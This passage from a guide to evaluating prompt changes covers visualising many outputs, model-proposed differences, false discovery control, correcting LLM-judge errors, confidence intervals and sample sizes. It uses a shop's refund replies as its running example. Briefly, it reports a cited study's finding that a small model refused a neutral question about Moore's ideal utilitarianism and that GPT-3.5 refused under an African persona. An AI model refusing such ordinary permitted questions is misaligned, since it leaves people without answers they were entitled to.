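5. It draws each output as one continuous line through its nodes, and makes a node larger when more outputs pass through it.

The result looks like this:

```
Damaged ---------+                               +--- refunds
                 |                               |
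                 +--- parcels/orders qualify for -+
                 |                               |
Late/Delayed ----+                               +--- vouchers
```

The graph makes it easy to see the shared frame and the two places where the outputs differ. But a reader who follows the bottom left branch into the top right one gets "Late parcels qualify for refunds", which no output contained and which is the promise the shop must not make. With three possible first words, two nouns and two endings, the graph allows 12 sentences, of which the model wrote three. Merging the outputs records which words follow which, but loses track of which beginning went with which ending.

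To address this problem, GROVE draws every output as its own line. In the example, both lines that start at "Late/Delayed" end at "vouchers", so a careful viewer won't be misled. Following one line among twenty through a crowded node is much harder. Clicking on a node fades every output that doesn't pass through it.

Two further rules limit the merging. GROVE doesn't merge two words if that would create a loop. If one reply has "sorry" before "late" and another has "late" before "sorry", only one of the pairs can merge. GROVE also lowers the similarity score by one twentieth for each place between the two words' positions. The word "voucher" in fifth place and the same word in sixteenth place score 1 − 11/20, or 0.45, and remain separate nodes. This keeps unrelated passages apart, but the shop's replies offer the voucher sometimes early and sometimes late, so a viewer could see several small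 "voucher" nodes and miss that most replies offer one.

GROVE compares common function words only by the words on either side of them. In the example, "for" before "refunds" and "for" before "vouchers" score 0.7, the average of 1 and 0.4, so they merge. This rule could also merge "with" and "without" in "with a receipt" and "without a receipt" if the software counts both as function words.

The user can simplify the picture further with two sliders. One lowers the similarity threshold so that more words merge, and the other fades words that appear in few outputs. Fading makes the main *modes*, the kinds of output that make up a large share of the distribution, stand out. It also hides rare failures, so someone looking for a refund that wasn't owed should leave it off.

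### Three tests against a plain list

GROVE's designers tested the graph against a scrollable list in three experiments on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants acted as game designers and looked at short descriptions of fantasy monsters and places. Each person did one block of tasks with the graph and one with the list, and the researchers varied the order.

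| Task | Took part | In the analysis | Accuracy with graph minus accuracy with list (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 44 | 26 | −0.057 (−0.098 to −0.015) |
| Answer questions about two prompts' sets of 20 | 40 | 40 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |

In the first task, participants answered about one more question in eight correctly with the graph. They saw two sets of outputs to the same prompt, generated at temperatures 0.1 apart, and had three minutes with each display to judge which set was more diverse for as many pairs as they could. The researchers counted the higher-temperature set as the more diverse one, which is true on average but may not hold for a particular pair of samples. In the shop's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 raises the share of replies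 that open with "Sorry" only from 66.5% to 69.6%, and a finite sample can easily reverse a difference that small. Temperature also directly affects word choice, which the graph displays, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a graph helps people see that 20 differently worded stories have the same plot.

In the second task, participants answered questions about 20 outputs, such as which name appeared most often, roughly what share mentioned a certain trait and which of several sentences the prompt could never have produced. They got about one more question in 18 right with the list. In the third task, they saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt mentioned a certain creature more often or which was more likely to have produced a given sentence. They got one more question in ten right with the list, mostly on questions about details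 such as names, phrases and percentages.

Exclusions weaken the first two results. Some participants ran out of time on one of the displays, and the researchers could only analyse people who completed both blocks. This excluded 11 of 47 people in the first experiment and 18 of 44 in the second. Those who remained may have been faster or more comfortable with the task. The third experiment excluded nobody, and its result is the most solid of the three.

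Finding specific differences between two prompts, where the plain list did better, is also the task most relevant to editing prompts. A person who adds "Be brief." wants to know what the new replies contain that the old ones didn't. The interviews found that people who work with language models need to reason about distributions, but that doesn't mean they need a graph. Many of the questions in the third task are about counting, and a short program would answer those better than either display.

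People's preferences were a poor guide to which display they used more accurately. In all three experiments, participants favoured the graph for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, even though they were less accurate with it in two of them. In the second experiment, the correlation between preferring a display and being more accurate with it was weak and not statistically significant.

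The participants' inexperience may have put the graph at a disadvantage, since they weren't practitioners and had never used the tool before, whereas lists are familiar to everyone. In the diversity task, their accuracy improved slightly faster with the graph than with the list. GROVE's designers conclude that the two displays are complementary, and the tool links them so that selecting an output in the list highlights its path in the graph, and filtering the graph filters the list. Of the participants' comments on a combined display, 80% were positive. But the experiments tested each display separately, so nobody yet knows whether people judge two prompts more accurately with both than with a list alone.

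Gero and colleagues' grid did beat a list on a similar comparison of two sets of outputs. The results may differ because the grid kept the full text in view, while the graph replaced it. The scoring could also explain the gap, since one study counted the differences people listed and the other checked their answers.

### When a graph becomes unreadable

GROVE's graphs work best when outputs are short and follow a similar order. The paths for English translations of a French poem split at a few words and then rejoin, and haikus on one subject share their opening phrases. The graph for "tell me a story about Seattle" at temperature 1 was so tangled that a viewer could learn only that the stories differ. Long outputs also produce tangled graphs, as do outputs that express similar ideas in different words.

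Sampling more outputs can make GROVE's graph harder to read, because each output adds another line and the graph can become what its designers call a hairball. A histogram, by contrast, becomes smoother as the sample grows. The shop's replies, at about 100 words, are already long for this kind of display. Splitting them into sentences would give fewer nodes, but also fewer matches.

*Global CoT Analysis*, an exploratory study on the Alignment Forum, ran into similar problems with reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The researchers generated up to 1,000 traces for one puzzle, grouped sentences of similar meaning and drew each trace as a path through the groups. Their first version merged any two sentences that were similar enough, so long chains of sentences, each similar to the next, ended up in one group even though the first and last had almost nothing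 in common. They fixed this by requiring each sentence to resemble every other sentence in its group. Even then, a graph of 100 traces had no structure that a person could see.

The graph still held useful information about the distribution that a computer could extract, even though looking at the graph was not a good way to get it. Given the beginning of a new trace, the researchers looked up the most similar paths in the graph and used them to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. On six test puzzles, this worked better than the same procedure without grouping and about as well as giving Gemini 3 Pro 20 sample traces and asking it for a prediction, although no method was very accurate.

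### Heatmaps of topic, style and format

A heatmap shows what each output contains but not its word order. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hintereiter and colleagues (2026) give each output a narrow column and each feature a row, with darker cells where the feature is more strongly present. Outputs from the same prompt form a block. Blocks for different prompts are placed side by side with the same rows, so a change between prompts appears as a row that is dark in one block and pale in the next.

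Three programs produce the rows. The first splits the outputs into sentences and sorts the sentences into topics that it finds in the text. An output's score for a topic is the probability that its best-matching sentence belongs to that topic. The second program counts grammatical features, such as present-tense verbs and questions, and groups features that tend to occur together into styles. The third counts formatting marks such as headings and bullet points. A language model then names the topics and styles. Each program processes all the outputs together, because running each prompt's outputs separately would produce different topics, which could not be compared across prompts.

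In one demonstration, Alnouri and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, what the right action is according to the philosopher G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarianism". They wrote polite, neutral and rude versions of the request and drew 100 outputs from each. The topic heatmap for the rude version had dark rows for refusals, including offers to help with something else and calls for a respectful discussion. The researchers had expected this because earlier work had found that rude prompts often lead to worse answers, but they had not expected the neutral version to produce refusals too. The model answered the polite version every time, and those answers covered more topics and used slightly more formatting.

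The heatmap made the refusals to the neutral version visible without anyone having to read 300 outputs. But the example doesn't show that politeness in general prevents refusals. It covers one question, one very small model and one wording for each level of politeness, and Alnouri and colleagues describe the pattern without giving a refusal rate.

Heatmaps can also make odd outputs stand out. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the persona of an African person and asked a question about telescopes, some columns were almost blank because those outputs were refusals. In a comparison of six models giving personal advice, one cell in the format heatmap showed that DeepSeek Reasoner had used a code block. When the researchers opened the output, they found that the block contained a flowchart for making the decision. A heatmap can only reveal oddities in features that have a row. An output with ordinary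 topics, style and formatting but a wrong delivery date would look like all the others.

The scoring also loses some distinctions. A topic's score comes from the single best-matching sentence, so a reply that mentions vouchers once can look the same as one that discusses nothing else. "We will refund you" and "we can't refund you" may well fall under one topic. The tool can also average all the columns in a block, which saves space but hides which features occur together. If half the replies both apologise and offer a voucher and the other half do neither, each feature averages 50%. The averages are the same if half the replies only apologise and the other half only offer a voucher.

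Alnouri and colleagues present four such demonstrations but no user study. They chose examples from earlier research partly to check that the heatmaps reproduced known findings, so they often knew what to look for. It is an open question whether a newcomer would find the same patterns, or find them faster than with a list. The researchers also report that larger samples can produce too many narrow and noisy topics, and that they had difficulty getting a stable set of categories when they used a language model to extract the features.

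### A procedure for a first look

No study has compared all these displays for judging a prompt change. The evidence so far supports using summaries to find what is worth reading and reading the full text for details. To see how "Be brief." changed its replies, the shop could start as follows.

1. Draw the same number of outputs from each prompt under the same settings, say 50, and store them in a table along with the prompt and settings.
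2. Hide the prompt labels. Give each output a random code and keep the key in a separate file. The person who wrote "Be brief." probably hopes that it worked, and will read more generously if the label is visible. Blinding is imperfect here because short replies give the new prompt away, but it still helps with the replies of middling length.
3. Shuffle the two sets together. Someone who reads all the old replies first will be more tired, and perhaps stricter or more lenient, by the time the new ones come up.
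4. Read the first 20 in full, in the shuffled order and without skipping, before any summary draws attention to particular features.
5. Use a summary view on all 100. A concordance suits a worry about particular words, such as "refund", while sentence highlighting suits a suspected template. A heatmap can reveal shifts in topic or format, and a graph can give a quick sense of variety if the outputs are short. Split the outputs into set A and set B for this step, but don't yet look up which is which. Open the full text behind anything surprising.
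6. Write down each candidate pattern in words that another person could apply. "Promises money back" will do, but "too generous" won't. Include patterns that seem equally common in both sets, since an unchanged problem also matters.

The shop should open the key only after that. Looking at 100 replies in this many ways will reveal some differences that arose by chance, so the list contains guesses to check on fresh outputs.

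## Deciding what to count and how many outputs to draw

After its first look at 100 replies, the shop has a list of patterns, such as "promises money back" and "blames the courier". Before checking these patterns on new replies, it has to decide what counts as an instance, how far to trust whoever does the counting, and how many replies to draw.

### Choosing a feature and writing a rule

Reif and colleagues point out that text, unlike numbers or categories, has no agreed units of variation. Two replies can differ in facts, tone, length or whether they refuse the customer's request, and no single number covers all of that. So the shop has to choose a *feature*, a property a judge can check in a single output, and write a rule for it.

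Some features hardly need a rule for what counts. A program can count words, or check the delivery date in a reply against the shop's records. Refusals are harder to define, because a reply can decline a refund but offer a voucher. Tone is harder still, because a rule that is easy to apply may not measure it well. "Uses the customer's name" is easier to apply than "sounds friendly", but it would also count cold replies that use the name.

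A rule for counting refund promises might read: "The reply commits the shop to returning some or all of the customer's money." Under this rule, "We'll refund you in full" counts and an offer of a voucher doesn't. "We'll make sure you're not out of pocket" is ambiguous, so the rule needs to say whether such phrases count. The quickest way to find these gaps is for two people to label the same 50 replies separately and discuss every disagreement.

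The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when a feature is rare. If two people each pick 5% of replies at random and label them as having the feature, they would still be expected to agree on 90.5% of all replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Agreement on 95% of replies then gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47, which is mediocre.

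People also change their rules as they read outputs. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. Someone at the shop may begin by accepting any polite apology, then decide after 30 replies that an apology which blames the courier doesn't count. The first 30 labels then follow a different rule from the rest. If the old prompt's replies came first, this change will look like an effect of the new prompt.

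The rule for what to count can change freely during a first round of reading, but it should stay the same once it is applied to new outputs. If it has to change again, every output from both prompts needs a new label.

New outputs also guard against patterns that stood out by chance. If 20 unrelated patterns each have a 30% chance of appearing in a reply under either prompt, the one that differs most between samples of 50 replies per prompt will typically show a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. In new replies, that pattern's gap will usually be much smaller.

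### Differences proposed by a model

A language model can draw up the list of patterns instead of a person. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two sets and had it complete a sentence about how the sets differ. Five texts show little about a whole distribution, so a second model checked each of the about 60 proposed descriptions on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set. In most pairs, a good description fits the text from the set it is meant to describe.

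The test used 54 pairs of sets that people had already described. With a smaller GPT-3 and no checking, one of the top five descriptions came close to the human one in 7% of cases. Adding the checking step raised this to 31%, then training the proposer for the task raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%.

For a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, told the proposer what the user wanted to learn and kept half of each set hidden from it. They scored a description $h$ by its validity,

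$$V(h) = P(h \text{ is true of a text from set A}) - P(h \text{ is true of a text from set B}).$$

If 12% of the new replies and 4% of the old ones promise money back, the description "promises money back" has a validity of 0.08, the difference between the two shares. On artificial sets with a known difference, GPT-4 identified that difference 8% of the time without a checking step and 27% with one. On real texts, the system reported 3,296 differences. Crowdworker checks were expensive, so the researchers picked 21 differences that looked likely to hold up, and 13 did.

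The model's estimates of the differences were less reliable in size than in direction. For all five differences the paper details, the model's estimate was larger than the crowdworkers'. In one comparison of airline reviews, the model estimated the gap in complaints about legroom at 0.38, while the crowdworkers estimated it at 0.16. The model computed its figure on the same half of the texts used to find the difference, which tends to inflate the estimate.

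Later tools follow the same plan. *VibeCheck* (2024) describes a system that searches three rounds of 20 examples each for traits that differ between models. The system then uses other prompts to measure how well judges agree about each trait and how well the traits predict which model wrote an output.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used a model to propose one difference for each of 135 groups of prompts, usually from 20 pairs of outputs. To test each proposal, another model scored outputs to prompts not shown to the first model, without being told where each output came from. Of the 135 proposals, 108 passed when the change was heavy retraining on reasoning traces, and about 41 passed when it was an edit to the model's knowledge. So most proposals may be right when the change is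 large but wrong when it is small, as prompt edits often are.

Pope and colleagues also tested a prompt change directly by adding an instruction that gave a model one of 36 personas. Nearly every proposal passed the statistical test, but only 65% of the prompt groups led to a description that matched the persona. The other groups mostly led to descriptions of related but vaguer traits. A proposal can therefore pass because it describes a difference that accompanies the real change, rather than the change itself. In the shop's case, "The replies are less apologetic" could pass merely because shorter replies have less room for apologies.

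*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest error rates. It measures the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. The rate was between 0.4 and 0.95 for several existing methods in which a model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. Using half of the outputs to find patterns and the other half to test them lowered the rate to about 0.1, but produced 36% fewer true discoveries from the same number of outputs. A new procedure that adjusts to the number of patterns actually tested recovered some of the lost discoveries.

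The shop can apply the same idea to its own list. If it tests 20 unrelated patterns that haven't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags, called the false discovery rate. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $k \times q/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags every difference up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit.

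With 20 tests and $q = 0.10$, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.04 and the rest are above 0.1, three patterns pass. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain harmless ways. Madras and colleagues chose a variant that works under any kind of dependence, which is safer when several patterns are versions of one another.

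### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Whoever applies the rule will make mistakes, and even a good judge can badly misestimate how common a rare feature is. Suppose 0.5% of replies promise a refund the shop doesn't owe, and a model judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The expected counts in 10,000 replies are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
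| Promises a refund not owed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 144.5 | 9,855.5 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 1.4% of replies as failures, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged replies are fine. These errors also make changes harder to detect. If an edit doubles the true rate from 0.5% to 1%, the flagged rate rises only from 1.4% to 1.9%.

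Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Let $q_1$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it flags, and $q_0$ its *specificity*, the share of other cases that it leaves alone. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will report $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ on average. Solving for $\theta$ gives

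$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.01445 + 0.99 - 1}{0.99 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.00445}{0.89} = 0.005.$$

This recovers the true 0.5%. The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

In practice the shop has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a *calibration set*, outputs that both a person and the judge have labelled. If that set contains 200 harmless replies, the judge should wrongly flag about two of them. If it flags one, the estimated specificity is 99.5% and the corrected failure rate is 1.1%. If it flags three, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. For a failure this rare, it makes more sense for a person to read every flagged reply and check a sample of the rest for missed failures.

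The correction is more stable for common features, but it still costs precision. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of acceptable outputs and rejects 70% of unacceptable ones, so that $J$ is 0.6. This judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. It would report the shop's 70% and 80% as 72% and 78%, shrinking a ten-point improvement to six. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

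$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has read, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs in the calibration set. A larger $n$ shrinks only the first term. With 100 labelled replies of each kind and a true rate of 70%, the margin of error stays at about 8 points either way, even if the judge reads a million replies. If a person labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and the shop ignored the judge altogether, the margin would be about 6 points.

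### When the judge treats two prompts differently

The judge may also make different mistakes on each prompt's outputs, which makes comparing two prompts harder. Suppose the shop calibrates the judge above on replies to the old prompt and finds that it accepts 90% of the acceptable ones. But it wrongly rejects some of the short replies to "Be brief." as curt, so it accepts only 75% of the acceptable ones.

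| | Old prompt | With "Be brief." |
|---|---|---|
| True share acceptable | 70% | 80% |
| Share the judge accepts | 72% | 66% |
| After correction with the old prompt's calibration | 70% | 60% |

The better prompt now looks ten points worse. The judge's raw verdicts already put the worse prompt ahead, and the correction widened the gap by dividing it by 0.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When the two models shared a calibration, a corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judges performed more similarly across the two models, and the estimates were better. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each of the compared systems,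 with an interval for the difference. Sharing a calibration is indefensible if that interval excludes zero, and may still be wrong if it includes zero.

Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the calibration set has a different share of acceptable outputs from the outputs under test. But this advantage depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on both sets, which is doubtful when a prompt edit changes style. A safer method is to have a person label a random subset of each prompt's outputs, subtract the judge's acceptance rate on that subset from the person's, and add the difference to the judge's overall rate. For "Be brief.", the judge accepts 66% overall, and the person's acceptance rate on the labelled subset would be about 14 points higher than the judge's, which gives the correct rate of 80%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered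 inference, and it works even if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two prompts' outputs.

### Can models do all the reading?

Models can now read every output the shop is likely to draw, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone there still needs to read them. A model can apply one rule to ten thousand replies in an afternoon, without skipping the fortieth because it looks like the others. Evidence also suggests that some model judges are good enough. Pope and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another when deciding whether a description matched a persona. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, Lee and colleagues calculated that a calibrated GPT-4.1-mini already gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels would on their own.

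On Chatbot Arena, however, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested beat human labels alone, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. Their formula implies that a judge that is equally good at accepting and rejecting has to be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, when the true rate is 50%. Better models will pass this threshold on more tasks, but the shop can't know whether a judge passes on its own task until a person has labelled some replies.

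The false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 that Madras and colleagues measured are a stronger reason for caution about open-ended reading, where a model reports whatever it notices. But testing those reports on fresh outputs solved most of that problem, and the testing can be automated. It is harder to replace people in deciding what matters. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-3 the purpose of a comparison, the share of fully relevant proposals rose from 52% to 79%, but someone had to know the purpose first. Criteria drift makes deciding what matters even harder to delegate.

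The evidence supports handing over most of the reading, but someone at the shop should still read enough replies to write the rule, then label a random sample of each prompt's replies and look at the flagged failures.

### Intervals for small samples

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate of acceptable replies depends on which replies happen to be drawn. If five replies out of five are acceptable, the true rate could be 100%, but a prompt with a true rate of 80% would also produce that result in about a third of samples. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates compatible with the count. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

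The textbook interval for an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ outputs is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent draws approximately follow a normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many evaluations have only tens or hundreds of questions, where the approximation is poor. The formula estimates the noise from the observed share rather than the true one, so five acceptable replies out of five appear to have no noise.

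The Wilson interval avoids this. It keeps every true rate $p$ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that $p$ itself implies. Solving for the two end points, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Acceptable replies | Normal approximation | Wilson |
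|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 210 of 300 | 65% to 75% | 65% to 75% |

A prompt that fails more than four times in ten can therefore still get a perfect score on five replies. A count of zero failures has the same problem, which is especially serious when failures are rare. At 300 replies the two methods agree.

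Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on tens of thousands of simulated datasets in which they knew the true rate. With 100 outputs, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed outputs, failed in a similar way. The error is modest at 100 outputs but serious at ten. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a simple share.

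A Bayesian calculation is recommended for comparing two prompts on small samples. It starts by treating every true rate of acceptable replies as equally likely, updates on the counts, and gives the probability that one prompt is better than the other. If 14 of 20 replies to the old prompt are acceptable and 16 of 20 to the new one, the probability that the new prompt is better is about three in four. That may be enough for an edit that is easy to undo.

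### How many outputs a comparison takes

To plan a comparison, the shop has to choose the smallest difference it wants to detect and two risks. The *significance level* is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and the *power* is the chance of detecting a difference that is real. At the usual 5% level and 80% power, the number of outputs needed from each prompt is approximately

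$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For true rates of 70% and 80%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 290 outputs per prompt. Samples of 50 per prompt, like the shop's first ones, would detect the improvement only about one time in five, so finding "no significant difference" with samples that small gives almost no information about a ten-point change.

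Detecting a smaller difference takes many more outputs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 outputs per prompt. An imperfect judge also raises the number needed if its mistakes shrink the measured difference. If it makes the same mistakes on both prompts and the measured rates become 72% and 78%, the shop needs about 810 judged outputs per prompt instead of 290.

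### Repeated outputs to the same input

These figures assume independent outputs to one complaint, but the shop will use its instruction on many complaints and wants to know how well the instruction works across all of them. Here an *input* is one complaint inserted into the instruction. If the shop draws ten replies to each of 100 complaints, the 1,000 replies aren't 1,000 independent observations of how the instruction performs on complaints in general.

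Complaints differ in difficulty. Almost any reply to a simple question about a late parcel may be acceptable, while most replies to an angry letter about a ruined wedding present may not be. Once the shop has seen three bad replies to the letter, a fourth tells it little. The *within-input correlation*, $\rho$, measures this. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs. With $m$ outputs to each input, the standard adjustment, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the number of independent outputs they are worth. For $\rho = 0.5$,

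$$\frac{1000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = \frac{1000}{5.5} \approx 182.$$

If the shop skipped this adjustment and found 70% of outputs acceptable, it would report a margin of error of about 3 points when the true margin is nearly 7. The shop needs the adjustment only because it wants to generalise to other complaints. If it cared only about these 100 complaints, the repeated outputs for each one would count in full.

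Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the adjustment on real evaluations. One used families of mathematics problems, each made up of variants of one template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

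The correlation for those templates was about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software repository, it was typically only 0.03, so the shop can't just use a value from another evaluation. Miller found a similar spread in reading tests with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by only 10% on another.

The easiest way to get a valid interval is to average the replies to each complaint and treat the 100 averages as the data. This works when there are many inputs. Bowyer and colleagues found that with only a few inputs, even standard errors adjusted for the grouping were too small, and a Bayesian model that included the groups did better.

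### Dividing a budget between inputs and repeats

If new inputs cost nothing, the shop should draw one output for each. At a correlation of 0.5, the amount of information in 1,000 outputs depends heavily on how the shop divides them among inputs.

| Complaints | Replies to each | Independent replies they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |

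Repeats are still useful. With only one reply per complaint, the shop can't tell a complaint that always goes wrong from one that goes wrong half the time. Repeats also help when inputs are scarce, but with diminishing returns. If the shop has only 100 complaints, ten replies to each give as much information as 182 independent replies, and a hundred replies to each give as much as 198. The limit is $100/\rho$, or 200. Miller makes the same point in terms of variance. Once the variance within inputs, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variance between inputs, more repeats add almost no precision.

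Often a new input costs something, since an employee may have to find the complaint, remove the customer's details and look up what the shop owes. If an input costs $c$ times as much as drawing and judging one output, the best number of repeats is

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

With $c = 9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that is three replies per complaint. Suppose the shop's budget equals the cost of 1,200 outputs. Three replies to each of 100 complaints use up the budget and give as much information as 150 independent replies. One reply to each of 120 complaints costs the same and gives as much as 120 independent replies, while ten replies to each of 63 complaints give as much as about 115.

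To use this formula, the shop needs a rough value for $\rho$, which it can get from a pilot. Suppose it draws four replies to each of 30 complaints. The variance of the 30 averages is 0.131, and the variance of single replies to the same complaint averages 0.105. Because each average covers four replies, a quarter of that 0.105, or 0.026, remains in the averages as noise. The variance between complaints is therefore 0.131 − 0.026 = 0.105, and $\rho$ is 0.105/(0.105 + 0.105), or 0.5. Such estimates are rough. In Qiu's mathematics evaluation, predictions of the growth in the standard deviation from 15-question pilots were almost exactly right on average, but predictions from single pilots were off by up to 16%.

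Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, suppose the probabilities of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every probability above a half becomes 1 and every other one becomes 0. This removes the noise within questions, but it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and drawing more outputs per question cannot reduce that variance. The result also describes a different output distribution from the one customers will get.

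Running both prompts on the same complaints saves far more. A hard complaint then lowers both scores, and its difficulty largely cancels when the shop subtracts one from the other. Suppose the true rates are 70% and 80%, the shop draws ten replies per complaint from each prompt, the within-input correlation is 0.5 for both prompts, and the two prompts' rates on the same complaint have a correlation of 0.8. With separate complaints for each prompt, the shop would need about 160 per prompt to detect the difference at the usual levels of significance and power. With shared complaints, it would need about 45 in all, or 900 replies. If it drew only one reply from each prompt per complaint, it would need about 175 shared complaints but only 350 replies.

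## Measuring recurring templates and lost variety

The shop can count refund promises by judging replies one at a time, but a template only shows up when someone compares outputs.

Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of made-up historical figures. Most of the figures were named Elara, and most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. Someone who asks for only one gets a believable biography and can't see the repetition. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, Elara's side of the bed is cold and a man named Liam wonders why she has vanished.

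Reif and colleagues also asked a model for the name of a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The model consistently answered Zeus and varied only the phrasing. A program that counts distinct texts would find plenty of variety in those outputs, even though they all name the same god. Highlighting or a heatmap may reveal such a pattern, but judging whether a prompt change made it better or worse requires a number, and each of the usual measures misses some kind of repetition.

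### Counting names and other labels

Suppose 20 invented biographies contain 12 Elaras, 4 Eleanors, 2 Tobiases and 2 Ingrids. The simplest measure is the share of the most common value, here 60%. It is easy to explain, and the Wilson interval (39% to 78%) shows how imprecise it is. But it doesn't show whether the other 40% contains three names or eight.

The *effective number* of kinds takes all the shares into account. It is the number of equally common kinds that would be as varied as the sample. Two versions are in common use, one based on entropy and one on squared shares:

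$$D_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 1.09 and $D_1$ is about 3.0. The squared shares add up to 0.42, so $D_2$ is about 2.4. Four equally common names would score 4 on both. The 0.42 is also the chance that two biographies picked at random, with replacement, share a name. $D_2$ gives rare names less weight than $D_1$ does, so it suits someone who worries about repetition, while $D_1$ suits someone who also cares about the unusual names.

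An effective number should always be reported with the share of the most common value. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed why in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, label what each output compared time to. Among the 617 outputs that committed to one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river and the rest were scattered over many alternatives. The effective number was 1.86, which on its own would suggest two common metaphors.

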